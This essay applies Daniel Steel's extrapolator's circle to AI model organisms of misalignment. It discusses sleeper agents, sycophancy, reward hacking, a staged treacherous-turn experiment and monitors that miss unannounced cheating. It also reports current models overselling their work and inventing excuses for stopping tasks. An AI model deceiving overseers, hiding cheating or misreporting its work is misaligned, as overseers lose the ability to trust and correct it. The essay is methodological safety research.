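# Daniel Steel's extrapolator's circle and what model organisms of misalignment can show

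## The extrapolator's circle and model organisms of misalignment

Scientists often experiment on one system to learn about a second that they cannot study fully. To show that the first is a good guide to the second, they seem to need the knowledge of the second that they were hoping to gain. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and the social sciences.

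AI safety researchers face the same problem with model organisms of misalignment, which are AI models they have deliberately made to misbehave in some way so that they can study the misbehaviour. The name comes from biology, where a model organism is a species, such as the rat, that stands in for humans. The researchers' real concern is other models, whose misbehaviour arises without anyone planning it.

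In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, for example, Africa and Mani (2026) turned open-source language models into 108 model organisms and put them through seven forms of consistency training, which pushes a model to give similar outputs to related inputs. The training generally suppressed reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose, but it tended to make sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42 percent of runs. To produce the sycophantic organisms, Africa and Mani had trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it, then checked whether the models would also confirm wrong answers. If a developer wants to use consistency training on a commercial assistant that flatters its users, though nobody intended it to, should the developer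 expect the flattery to get worse?

The source is the system that researchers study, and the target is the system their conclusion is about. (Steel calls the source the "model", which is confusing when both systems are AI models.) When toxicologists feed a chemical to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people, rats are the source and people are the target. Extrapolation means applying a causal claim about the source to the target when we can't assume that the two are alike.

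*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Sean Trott's review of Steel's book, applies these ideas to language models. Its example is cognitive science, where researchers use language models as stand-ins for human minds. They often debate this practice but rarely spell out which inferences it supports. No published work appears to apply Steel's account to model organisms of misalignment. The steps from rats to these model organisms are therefore inferences from two separate literatures, and neither Steel nor the AI researchers have endorsed them.

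### Simple induction

The easiest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it should not. In practice, this relies on a rough criterion of relatedness, such as common ancestry for animals or type of economic system for societies. For AI, the criterion would be that source and target are both large language models of similar design.

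As Trott points out, simple induction makes an extrapolation easier to justify the less one knows about either system. Someone who has studied neither rats nor people may extrapolate from one to the other, because they know of none of the differences that would oblige an expert to hold back. One can defend the policy as a starting point, but it is hard to see why the default should be similarity rather than difference. The policy also doesn't help researchers judge how much of a result still holds once they have found a difference, which is when they would most like to know.

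Relatedness is also weaker evidence than it looks that a result will carry over. In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, LaFollette and Shanks (1995) cite figures from cancer testing in which the results for rats and mice agreed for only 70 percent of the substances tested, and for 51 percent when the comparison concerned cancers at a specific site. Rats and mice are much more closely related than rats and people. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Szablewski and colleagues found that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe, meaning the combination of training method, data and starting model. If results do not carry over reliably from one organism to the next, the fact that an organism is a language model is weak evidence that its results will carry over to other language models.

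### What an account of extrapolation has to explain

Russo's review of Steel's book, *Comparative process tracing* (2009), explains that Steel finds two problems with earlier accounts of extrapolation. A better account must solve what Steel calls the problem of difference, by justifying extrapolation even when the source and target differ in ways that affect the result, and it must also escape the extrapolator's circle.

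The problem of difference is worse than it first appears, because systems can differ at several depths. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, uses the example of smaller school classes. Let X be the reduction in class size, Y the pupils' results and W the quality of the teachers, and suppose that

Y = c + bX + gWX + v

where c is a constant and v covers all other influences. One more unit of X then changes Y by b + gW. Two school systems may differ in W because one has better teachers, and a statistician who has measured teacher quality in both can adjust for that. But they may also differ in g, the number that fixes how W alters the effect, and g may even change sign. Khosrowi's illustration is extra tuition, which helps pupils in one place to go over their lessons and harms them in another, where classmates look down on those who need it. Or the second system may contain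 no causal path from X to Y at all. Adjusting for W is worth the trouble only if the two systems match at these deeper levels, and no amount of work on the source alone can establish that they do.

The same holds for an organism and an ordinary model. In the easy case, the misbehaviour may simply be stronger in one of them. In harder cases, a form of safety training might weaken the misbehaviour in the organism but strengthen it in the ordinary model, or the ordinary model might have come to misbehave by a route that the organism lacks.

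So researchers have to learn something about the target, but extrapolation is worth doing only because the target is hard to study. To escape this circle, they must explain how they could know that source and target are alike in the respects that matter "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target", as Steel puts it in a passage that Trott quotes. Researchers have no warrant for the inference until they have run the right tests on the target, and by then they already have their answer and the source is redundant.

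Khosrowi gives the basic structure of the circle. Suppose that X causes Y in the source through an intermediate step Z, and that researchers want to know whether X causes Y in the target. One natural way to find out is to check whether the same mechanism, the chain from X through Z to Y, exists in the target. This requires learning that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y there. Together, those two facts already tell the researchers that X causes Y in the target, and they could have learned both without studying the source.

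In an AI version, X might be training that penalises a model for the cheating its overseers catch. Z is an ability, acquired in that training, to tell when the overseers would notice cheating, and Y is cheating when they would not. Researchers find the whole chain in a model organism and want to know whether the same training has the same effect on a commercial model. To confirm the chain, they would have to show that the training gave the commercial model this ability and that the ability leads it to cheat unobserved, and once they had shown that, they would no longer need the organism.

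Steel's two requirements are in tension, because allowing for differences between the source and the target takes knowledge of the target, and the more we know about the target, the less we need the source. Extrapolation may still be possible, but a successful method has to use information about the target that does not settle the question by itself. Steel's proposal, comparative process tracing, tries to do this by comparing mechanisms only at the stages where an important difference is likely.

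### The earlier argument against animal experiments

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks used this argument against researchers' claims for animal experiments in the 1990s, before it was called the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi credits it jointly to them and Steel. In their 1995 paper, LaFollette and Shanks held that an animal can serve as a test of a causal claim about people only if there are no causally relevant differences between the animal and people. Researchers can be confident of that only after testing people, but the main attraction of animal tests was that they would make tests on people unnecessary. In *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, LaFollette and Shanks (1996) presented this as a dilemma, because the evidence that would justify trusting the animal would also make the animal less useful.

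They also responded to the obvious replies, one of which is that systems that do the same job probably work in the same way. Lungs are a counterexample. Birds and mammals both fully oxygenate their blood, but air sacs help move air through a bird's lungs in one direction, while a mammal uses a diaphragm to draw air in and push it out again. Similarly, if a model organism and an ordinary model produce the same deceptive sentence, that alone is poor evidence that the same process produced it.

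Another reply is that animal tests have a good record in practice. The philosopher Ronald Giere had observed that all of the roughly thirty agents definitely known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks answered that a useful test must clear harmless substances as well as catch harmful ones, and cited a study in which rats developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that were probably harmless to people. A good record also supports a prediction about a new substance only if the substances already tested are representative of it, which is itself a question about causes. This second objection applies fairly strongly to model organisms. To build a track record for them, researchers would need to make predictions from model organisms and then check them against models that had become misaligned on their own.

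LaFollette and Shanks overreach in demanding that there be no relevant differences at all. Hardly any two systems would meet that condition, including two people. Steel keeps their dilemma but, on Russo's reading, does not require the absence of causally relevant differences. LaFollette and Shanks did allow that animals are a good source of hypotheses about people, as long as something else is used to test the hypotheses. Degeling and Johnson (2013), in *Evaluating animal models*, reject the way LaFollette and Shanks classified animal models but accept that the pair's worry about carrying results over to people remains.

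One part of their critique also applies to model organisms of misalignment. In *Causal Disanalogy I*, another chapter of their 1996 book, LaFollette and Shanks describe "intervention disanalogies", differences that the experiment itself introduces. An experimenter may induce a disease in an animal by a route quite unlike the one by which people fall ill. A treatment may then relieve the induced symptoms but fail against the natural disease, even though the two look the same. The developer with the flattering assistant faces this problem, because Africa and Mani induced sycophancy with arithmetic problems, which are probably not what made the assistant flatter its users.

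### The 2023 agenda

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued for building model organisms because there was then almost no strong empirical evidence of the two failures that worried them most. In deceptive inner misalignment, a model performs well in training so that it will reach deployment, where it pursues a different goal. In sycophantic reward hacking, a model behaves well where people monitor it carefully but does things like take over its own reward signal where they monitor it less. They thought evidence was scarce largely because each failure requires several tendencies and abilities at once, such as deceptive reasoning and an understanding of being an AI in training.

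Their plan was to build the failures piece by piece. Researchers would first demonstrate each component alone, giving the model as much help as it needed (the proposal calls this "spoonfeeding"), then withdraw the help by degrees, and at last join the components into one demonstration from end to end. One suggested experiment tests for a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until deployment and then changes course. The steps are these:

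1. A prompt instructs the model to pursue a hostile goal, such as telling users that the AI hates them, and explains that a label will mark each conversation as training or deployment.
2. The model reasons in a private scratchpad, which the researchers remove before scoring its answer.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that look helpful, harmless and honest.
4. The researchers switch the label to deployment and see whether the hostile goal comes back.

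If it does, they repeat the test with less help. They might train the instruction into the model so it no longer needs the prompt, or remove the label so the model has to infer from the text whether it is in training.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a scientific and a political case for building model organisms. The scientific case was that safety researchers were choosing their methods on philosophical grounds, with no instance of the problem to try them on. Researchers who build deception into a model know it is there, so they can test whether oversight, adversarial testing or interpretability tools catch it. They can also vary the training to learn which factors, such as how often the wrong behaviour is rewarded, make misbehaviour more likely. The political case, which Hubinger and colleagues called the case for global coordination, was that laboratories and governments would accept burdensome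 measures, such as a pause in building larger models, only on strong evidence. They drew a comparison with the Montreal Protocol, which was easier to reach because of the scientific consensus on damage to the ozone layer. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39), Hubinger discussed two papers that came out of the agenda, "Sleeper Agents" and "Sycophancy to Subterfuge".

They also expected to learn something whether the organisms proved hard or easy to make. If hard, alignment would be easier than feared, and if easy, the problem would be more widespread. But the difficulty of producing a failure on purpose bears on the chance of its happening by accident only if the two routes have something in common, and that is in doubt.

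The model organisms agenda is aimed at a target that researchers cannot yet examine. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned that a model that is very good at deception will evade the methods meant to detect it, so researchers should build up an understanding from known cases and apply it to models about to be deployed, even where nobody can check those models directly. That is extrapolation in Steel's sense, and it starts from the circle's premise that direct study of the target is limited. But the obstacle differs from the toxicologist's. A toxicologist cannot ethically run the decisive experiment on people, but could believe its result. An AI developer can run as many behavioural tests on the target as it likes and still not know whether a good result means good behaviour or successful concealment. In 2026 Africa and Mani still justified using model organisms on the grounds that naturally occurring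 misalignment is hard to evaluate, because the truth about it is often unknown and confounding factors are difficult to control.

Hubinger and colleagues saw the danger of an intervention disanalogy, though they did not use the term. One objection they listed to their own proposal was that the mechanisms that produce misalignment in an organism might differ from those that would produce it in practice, so a remedy for one might not work on the other. They suggested making organisms by many different routes and looking for conclusions that hold across all of them. This is sensible, since a finding that changes with the route gives little reason to expect anything in particular of the target. But it only compares sources with other sources. If every route relies on examples that researchers selected, and natural misalignment arises in some other way, a conclusion could hold across all the organisms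 and still be false of the target. Ruling that out requires at least a partial comparison with the target itself.

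## How to compare a source with its target: comparative process tracing

In Steel's procedure for partial comparison, researchers first learn the mechanism in the source, by process tracing or other experiments. They then compare source and target only at the stages where the two are "most likely to differ significantly". Process tracing means reconstructing the path from a cause to its effect one link at a time. As Khosrowi describes it, researchers work out what traces a suspected mechanism would leave, preferably ones that nothing else would, and then look for them.

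The second step depends on judging where significant differences are likely. Steel counts a difference as significant if it would change whether the causal claim is true of the target. Researchers judge where to look from what they know about related systems. Toxicologists, for example, look closely at metabolism because how a body breaks down a chemical often determines whether the chemical causes cancer. At the stages they don't compare, researchers assume that the source and target are alike because related systems have usually been alike there. This is still simple induction, but it covers only some of the stages and is supported by past comparisons. AI researchers have had much less time to make such comparisons.

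### Bottlenecks

Researchers can sometimes compare even fewer stages. Khosrowi illustrates this with a chain:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Here C is exposure to a chemical, Y is cancer, and the letters in between are steps in how the body processes the chemical. Suppose source and target are most likely to differ at Z and at E. If E is a bottleneck, a late stage through which every influence of C on Y must pass, researchers need to compare only E. If increasing C changes E in the target as it does in the source, the influence of C must have got past Z. Z may still work differently in the target, but not in a way that blocks the effect. If E does not respond, something upstream has blocked the influence, though the researchers won't know where.

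Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, report two conditions that Steel places on this shortcut. First, no path may bypass the bottleneck. If Z also acts on Y directly, source and target can match at E and still differ at Y. Second, the upstream stages must leave a distinctive mark on the bottleneck, because otherwise a difference at Z might not show up at E. Pérez-González and Iranzo think researchers rarely know enough about a mechanism to confirm both conditions.

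A match at E also leaves the last link, from E to Y, untested in the target. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* points out that the source and target must still be alike between the bottleneck and the outcome. A bottleneck close to the outcome is more useful than an early one because it leaves less to assume.

### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould on spoiled food. Toxicologists knew that it causes cancer in rats, but they had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but those populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, a leading cause of that cancer. A randomised trial would have meant giving people a suspected carcinogen. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether people respond to aflatoxin more like rats or more like mice.

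Aflatoxin B1 becomes toxic only after the body converts it into a reactive form, as Eaton (2025) explains in a review of some sixty years of research on differences between species. This conversion is part of phase I metabolism. In phase II, other enzymes can make the reactive product harmless. Any of this product that remains can bind to DNA, forming a DNA adduct that can lead to mutations.

Trott quotes Steel's comparison of mice, rats and people. In phase I, all three turn aflatoxin into the same product, and mice do so fastest. In phase II, mice detoxify that product extremely well, while rats and people do not. Someone who compared only phase I would have expected mice to be at least as vulnerable as rats.

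Further along the chain, researchers found adducts at guanine sites in the DNA of living rats' liver cells. These cells had unusually many mutations in which an adenine-thymine pair replaced a guanine-cytosine pair. The same mutation appeared in activated oncogenes (genes that drive cancer) in exposed rats but not in control animals. It also appeared in human cells exposed to aflatoxin in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat was a better guide to people than the mouse.

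The human evidence about the mechanism came largely from cells and blood samples. DNA damage in laboratory cells does not establish whether a person would develop a tumour. The human evidence about cancer came from population studies, in which the link between aflatoxin and liver cancer remained after epidemiologists allowed for hepatitis B, though such studies may miss some other cause of the tumours. The two kinds of evidence are stronger together, because hepatitis B could explain some of the tumours in the population but not the damage that aflatoxin did to human cells in the laboratory.

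The comparison also gave a hint about the size of the effect. Human cells had more adducts than rat cells, so the effect in rats may be a lower bound on the effect in people. But as Trott notes, the human cells were in a dish, while the rat cells were in living animals. Some of the difference may come from growing cells in a dish, and testing rat cells in a dish would help to show how much.

### The extrapolation theorem

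Steel supports the procedure with a theorem, which Russo sets out in her review. Suppose X makes Y more likely in the source, and the pathways from X to Y there do not have opposing effects on Y. (Steel calls such a mechanism "positively consonant".) Then X makes Y more likely in the target if and only if the mechanism is intact in at least some members of the target population. The mechanism is not intact in members with a disrupting factor, something that blocks every pathway from X to Y.

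Some invented numbers show how much this establishes. Suppose that a chemical raises the risk of cancer by 0.10, or ten percentage points, in people whose mechanism is intact, and has no effect on anyone else. If 30 percent of people have an intact mechanism, the average effect is

0.30 × 0.10 = +0.03

If the share were 5 percent, the average effect would be +0.005, and if the share were 90 percent, the effect would be +0.09. A researcher who knows only that the share is above zero knows that the chemical raises the average risk, but not by how much.

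Now suppose that the chemical also lowers everyone's risk by 0.05 through a second pathway. The average effect becomes

0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02

The chemical now lowers the average risk, although the harmful pathway works as before. This is why the theorem needs its condition about conflicting pathways. Russo states the condition for the source, but the sum shows that it must also hold in the target. If people had a protective pathway that rats lack, studying rats would not reveal it.

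Many decisions require knowing only the direction of an effect. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, describe how working groups at the International Agency for Research on Cancer judge the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer in people, without trying to estimate how much it raises the risk. Estimating the increase would require a closer match between the mechanisms in animals and in people. Developers who test a safety method on a model organism will often want to know the size of its effect, because a method that makes a commercial model only slightly less deceptive may not be worth using.

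Russo objects that the theorem does not achieve the purpose of extrapolation. It supports the conclusion that X promotes Y in the target, but it does not establish which mechanism is at work there, because several could produce the same probabilities. This matters little to a regulator deciding whether to restrict a chemical, but more to someone who wants to treat the disease by interrupting a particular step.

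### Whether the procedure escapes the circle

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that comparative process tracing does not escape the extrapolator's circle. To show that phase I is similar across the species, Steel cites a study that included humans, and his evidence about phase II also depends on human material. Every comparison therefore needed a study of the target, which in their view made the corresponding animal work redundant. They argue that bottlenecks don't help. If researchers already know where the bottleneck is in the target, they no longer need the source to learn about the stages before it, and they can show that the later stages match only by studying the target again.

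One can reply that the human studies examined only one stage of the process. They showed how human tissue handles aflatoxin, but not that aflatoxin gives people cancer. Howick and colleagues themselves complain that the phase II study used only blood samples and measured no clinical outcomes. This criticism is fair, but it weakens their charge of redundancy. If the human studies could not show that aflatoxin leads to cancer, the rat studies still added something, because researchers could follow the process in rats all the way to a tumour.

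Khosrowi credits Steel with the premise of this reply, that partial knowledge of the target need not reveal the whole effect. The rest is a reconstruction, since Steel's book came out five years before the objection.

Benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical found in coal tar and tobacco smoke, is a second case in which animal studies were not redundant. When the cancer agency evaluated it, the studies of cancer in people were too weak to establish even a correlation. But the chemical had caused tumours in species as different as mice, monkeys and ducks, and both laboratory and human studies supported a mechanism by which it could cause cancer in people. The agency classified it as carcinogenic to humans. Wilde and Parkkinen interpret this as an extrapolation based on mechanisms. The case shows scientists using partial knowledge of the target to reach a conclusion they could not have reached from the human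 cancer studies alone, though the agency's verdict does not prove that the inference was sound.

Howick and colleagues are right that checking every link in the target would bring the circle back. Comparative process tracing avoids the circle only to the extent that researchers can leave some links unchecked, and its conclusions are then only as reliable as the reasons for assuming that those links are similar. The philosopher Julian Reiss, who reviewed Steel's book in 2010, questioned whether even the aflatoxin research had avoided the circle. In that case, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in people, an advantage that many extrapolations lack.

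### Pathways that nobody knew about

Howick and colleagues also point out that researchers may misidentify a bottleneck or miss a pathway that bypasses it. Their main example is a trial of drugs against irregular heartbeats. Doctors thought extra heartbeats raised the risk of sudden death, so they expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. The trial assigned 1,827 heart attack survivors to one of three such drugs or a placebo. Ten months later, the investigators stopped the drugs because too many patients were dying. Among patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 4.5 percent had died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 percent of those on placebo. The drugs had set off a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected.

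This was a failed prediction from a mechanism, not a failed extrapolation from one population to another. In Steel's procedure, researchers start with a total effect they have measured in the source. That measurement already includes the influence of any hidden pathway that source and target share, so the greater danger is a pathway that exists only in the target.

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes a case of this kind, the 2006 trial of the antibody TGN1412. The drug activates immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. Investigators had tested it on monkeys, whose version of the receptor is identical to the human one in the part outside the cell, and had seen no serious harm. They then gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in monkeys, and the volunteers suffered a runaway immune reaction. A likely explanation is that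 the type of cell that drove the reaction carries the receptor in people but not in monkeys, so the monkey tests could not have revealed the danger.

Laboratory evidence has a further problem, even when it comes from the right species. In laboratory tests, St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. Yet a clinical study cited by Howick and colleagues suggested that it did not lower the concentrations of certain steroids in patients, presumably because the body compensated. The same doubt applies to the evidence from human cells in the aflatoxin case.

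Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, nonetheless calls Steel's procedure the best analysis of extrapolation so far. He considers it close in spirit to older accounts based on analogy, but more detailed. Steel accepted the connection and in 2010 restated his account as a theory of argument by analogy, explaining how distinctive marks, or "fingerprints", help researchers tell a real similarity between mechanisms from a misleading one.

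Guala also suggests that some extrapolations may need no process tracing. Early research on cholesterol may be an example. Experimenters found that feeding cholesterol to rabbits hardened their arteries, and others repeated the result in more species, though not in rats or dogs. They did not know the mechanism well enough to compare it with the human one, but they could argue that so many different animals were unlikely to give the same result for reasons peculiar to each species. Hubinger and colleagues' plan to make model organisms by many different routes relies on similar reasoning.

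### Ruling out a source

Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that comparative process tracing is better at showing that an extrapolation is unjustified than at justifying one. Researchers can reject an extrapolation by finding a single relevant difference, often with very incomplete knowledge of both mechanisms, but to justify one they have to know about all or most of the stages where an important difference is likely.

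Howick and colleagues discuss an example, the arthritis drug benoxaprofen. It worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients in ordinary use. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have reduced liver function. Doctors could have suspected a problem from that one difference, without a full account of how the drug worked in either group.

Whether a difference between source and target rules out an extrapolation depends on how precise the claim is. Rats and people differ in how many adducts they form, which matters when estimating the risk from aflatoxin, but results in rats can still be evidence that aflatoxin causes cancer in people. Pérez-González and Iranzo therefore go too far if they mean that any relevant difference rules out any extrapolation.

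Ruling out a source also does not show that the effect is absent from the target. Compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and the company developing it nearly gave up. The biochemist Akira Endo and his colleagues then found that the rat's liver responds to the drug by making more of the enzyme the drug inhibits. This gave them a reason to disregard the result in rats, but they still needed evidence that the drug would work in other species. Some came from dogs and monkeys, in which compactin lowered cholesterol substantially.

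## How to state the inference when the target does not yet exist

In the aflatoxin case, researchers wanted to explain liver cancers that had already occurred. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, because it attributes an effect already seen in the target to a suspected cause. In predictive extrapolation, researchers forecast what a cause will do in a target where neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred.

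One case can involve both attribution and prediction. The developer whose assistant flatters its users is attributing when it asks what caused the flattery, and predicting when it asks how consistency training would affect it, because the assistant has not had that training yet. Claims about future deceptive models are always predictions.

### Why data from the target may not help

Khosrowi illustrates the difficulty with bed nets. Suppose that handing out free insecticide-treated nets has reduced malaria in population A, and a government wants to know whether it would do the same in population B. The nets work through a short chain:

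X → Z → Y

X is the number of nets handed out, Z is the number that people hang up properly, and Y is malaria infection. Z is the doubtful step because in some places people use the nets for fishing.

If people in B had owned nets for years, a statistician could look for signs of the chain in survey data. Households that received nets should have more of them properly hung, and households with properly hung nets should have less malaria. But nobody in B has a net. X and Z are zero for everyone, so they cannot correlate with anything, and data on malaria in B cannot show what nets would do there, however much is collected. The government could hand out some nets in B and watch what happens, but it hoped to avoid that experiment.

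Khosrowi suggests some partial ways round this. Researchers could catch mosquitoes in B and test whether the insecticide kills them, which would check part of the chain without giving anyone a net. They could also ask people what they would do with a free net. People may misjudge their own behaviour or have a reason to lie, and researchers couldn't tell from the answers how far malaria would fall, but people may well say that they would use the net for fishing.

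Both remedies have rough equivalents in AI. Before a deceptive model appears, a developer can check whether its current model can tell a test from ordinary use. Many forms of deception would require this ability. The developer can also ask the model what it would do in some future situation, but a deceptive model would probably give the same reassuring answer as an honest one.

Population B exists, but Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) point out in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that alignment researchers have no target model to compare their organisms with and don't know what it will look like. They suggest making organisms by a route that could plausibly produce the target, in the hope that similar training leads to similar internal workings. That hope is reasonable, but it is still an assumption about the target.

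### When a match is not enough

Even if source and target match in the values of their variables, they may differ at Khosrowi's other two levels, the strength of effects and the structure of the mechanism. In his general equation, one more unit of a treatment X changes the outcome Y by

ΔY/ΔX = b + gW

For an AI example, let X be the amount of safety training and Y the resulting fall in the share of conversations in which a model deceives its user. W is a score for how well the model can tell tests from real use. Then b is the effect of a unit of training on a model with no such ability, and g is how much each point of W changes that effect. Suppose that b = 0.6 and W = 1 in both the organism and the target, but that g is −0.1 in the organism and −0.5 in the target. (All these numbers are invented.) The effects are

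Organism: 0.6 + (−0.1 × 1) = 0.5

Target: 0.6 + (−0.5 × 1) = 0.1

If both models start out deceiving users in 70 percent of conversations, one unit of training brings the organism down to 20 percent but the target only to 60. Researchers who had measured W in both models would have found that it matched exactly, and would have had no reason to adjust their forecast. The strengths might differ this way if the organism deceives out of habit, because it was trained on examples of deception, while the target uses its ability to recognise tests to choose when to deceive.

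The adjustment would have worked if the models had differed only in W. With W = 3 in the target and g = −0.1 in both, the formula correctly gives 0.3. If the models differ in structure, the formula may not describe the target at all, because the target's deception might depend on a process that safety training does not affect.

It is difficult to find out g in the target. Observational data can mislead if a third factor, such as model size, affects both W and the response to training. An experiment that varied X and W together would reveal g, but researchers would have to train the target and record the result, which brings back the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi also considers proxies, which are observable features that tend to accompany a difference in g. He is sceptical because researchers would have to know that the proxy accompanies g in both systems, and because many relevant features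 of people appear only after the intervention. The same may be true of AI models.

### Four kinds of claim

How much of this matters depends on the claim. Researchers use organisms to argue that a behaviour is possible, that some factor causes it, that a remedy or detector works on it, or that it is likely in ordinary models. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* has a scale of realism that helps to sort these claims. From least to most realistic, its steps are:

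1. A model shows the behaviour after researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
2. The behaviour appears in training that makes it more likely than usual, for instance because a reward hack is easy to find.
3. The behaviour appears in fairly normal training.
4. The behaviour appears even though the training was meant to discourage it.

An organism from the bottom of the scale is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. If researchers train a language model to carry out a treacherous turn and it does, a language model can carry one out. They need to extrapolate only to claim that some other model could do it too. Failing to make the organism shows much less. A commenter on Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) observed that organisms can show that a failure exists but can never prove that it doesn't.

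To test a causal claim, we need to compare models that differ only in the suspected factor. One way to do this is to leave something out of ordinary training. The blog post *on model organisms 1* (2026), by a researcher at Arcadia Impact, likens this to a knockout mouse, in which biologists disable one gene to learn what it does. Its AI examples include models trained to be helpful but not to be honest or harmless. This comparison can establish what the factor does in the model organism. For the claim to hold in the target, the factor must also have a working causal path to the behaviour there, and no stronger path may cancel its effect.

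Claims about remedies and detectors depend less on how the misbehaviour began than on what keeps it going and what signs it leaves. Those signs vary even between models that misbehave in similar ways. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it did so. Kimi K2.5 also cheated, but Yudelson and Ivanov never saw it say so. A monitor that searched for such announcements would appear to work very well if tested only on GPT-OSS 120b, but it would not detect Kimi K2.5's cheating.

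Ward describes a way to test remedies that requires less similarity between organism and target. Researchers deliberately make a worst-case organism, whose misbehaviour should be harder to prevent or uncover than anything in the real target. If a method works on the worst case, it should also work on the target, even if the two are otherwise quite different. The test assumes that the organism is harder instead of assuming that it resembles the target, and this assumption also needs evidence. When a commenter objected to relying on hope here, Ward agreed that there must be good reason to make the assumption. There is some reason to fear that organisms are easier instead. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), investigated the suspicion that the usual ways of making organisms leave hidden behaviours unrealistically easy to find.

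The claim that a behaviour is likely needs the most support, because it depends on what developers will do as well as on how models respond. Suppose a training flaw produces deception in 90 percent of the runs that contain it, but only 1 percent of runs contain it. The flaw then produces deception in 0.9 percent of all runs. An experiment in which every run has the flaw can provide the 90 percent figure, if that rate carries over to the target, but it can't show how common the flaw will be. Even a model organism at the top of the scale shows only what happened under one developer's training, so claims about other developers' models still require extrapolation.

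### How much steering tells us

In the comments on *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader suggested that the effort needed to produce a behaviour measures how strongly the model was disposed against it. Another reader agreed with most of this but objected that the proposal's own experiments involve a great deal of "spoonfeeding". This second reader cared about what models would do without such help, and argued that experiments with any help at all were not very informative about that.

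The proposal itself contains an answer similar to the first reader's suggestion. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to measure how far away a failure was by how much unrealistic steering it took to produce. A behaviour that persists as researchers reduce the steering is better evidence about unaided models than any single demonstration. But this only measures how hard the behaviour is to produce by the researchers' own method. A behaviour that is hard to induce with prompts might still be easy for a model to pick up from a badly designed reward. The objection therefore seriously weakens claims about how likely a behaviour is, but it has little force against showing that the behaviour is possible, or against using a steered model to find out whether a detector misses something.

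Hubinger and colleagues also drew a conclusion about likelihood from heavily steered models. They imagined building many organisms that carry out treacherous turns, then training them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard safety method. If this removed the deception from all of them, they wrote, it would be evidence that treacherous turns are unlikely to arise in practice. They did not expect that result, but the inference is worth testing.

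Removing deception from every model organism is evidence that safety training would remove it from a real model, though perhaps not strong evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that deception in a real model would survive safety training. The chance of removing it from every organism might be 80 percent if real deception would not survive, and still 40 percent if it would, because deception that researchers have implanted may be more fragile. By Bayes' theorem, removing it from every organism should then lower the researcher's probability that real deception survives from 50 to 33 percent. If the organisms resembled the target much more closely, so that the 40 percent became 10, the probability would fall to 11 percent. The strength of the evidence depends on this resemblance, which the experiment does not measure. Adding more organisms does not help much if they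 all have the same weakness.

Timing is a further problem, because these organisms would get their hostile goal before safety training began. A model that became deceptive during safety training would have done so under the same pressure that was supposed to remove the deception, so its deception would likely withstand that pressure. Removing the hostile goal from every organism would therefore be weak evidence that safety training would work on such a model.

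In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), misbehaviour that researchers had implanted in language models persisted through standard safety training. This establishes that developers cannot rely on such training to remove whatever bad behaviour a model has, and the conclusion hardly depends on how the model acquired the behaviour.

To carry the result over to a model that became deceptive without anyone's help, one would have to assume more:

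- The model is already deceptive when its safety training starts, or becomes so during it.
- Whatever preserves the implanted behaviour also preserves the deception that arose by itself.
- The developer's safety training is no better at removing deception than the training in the experiment.

The second assumption is the most doubtful, and it could fail in either direction. Deliberate training may fix a behaviour more firmly than ordinary training would, or a behaviour that arises unplanned may be more entangled with everything else the model has learned. According to *on model organisms 1*, the Sleeper Agents models are like mice bred to develop a disease, and are probably not very representative of a model that became deceptive naturally. Mouse cancers, for example, typically appear in young, healthy animals, while human cancers often appear in old people with weak immune systems.

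### What researchers can study now

Researchers can already study part of the target, because future models will probably descend from present ones and go through similar training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that in ordinary use, two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, oversold their work and sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping before finishing a task. The post relies mainly on its author's experience with difficult tasks, which probably made these problems more common or more visible, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are in general. But nobody had to implant this behaviour. Researchers can ask what caused it, which is attributive extrapolation, and check whether a remedy developed on a model organism works on it. They still have to extrapolate from sloppy work and bad excuses to deception that a model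 successfully hides.

The training process is available too, at least roughly. As *on model organisms 1* notes, AI researchers who suspect that a real training process causes a problem can, with enough money and effort, reproduce something like it, whereas biologists cannot create their own species. It is as if the government could build a village much like those in B and hand out nets there.

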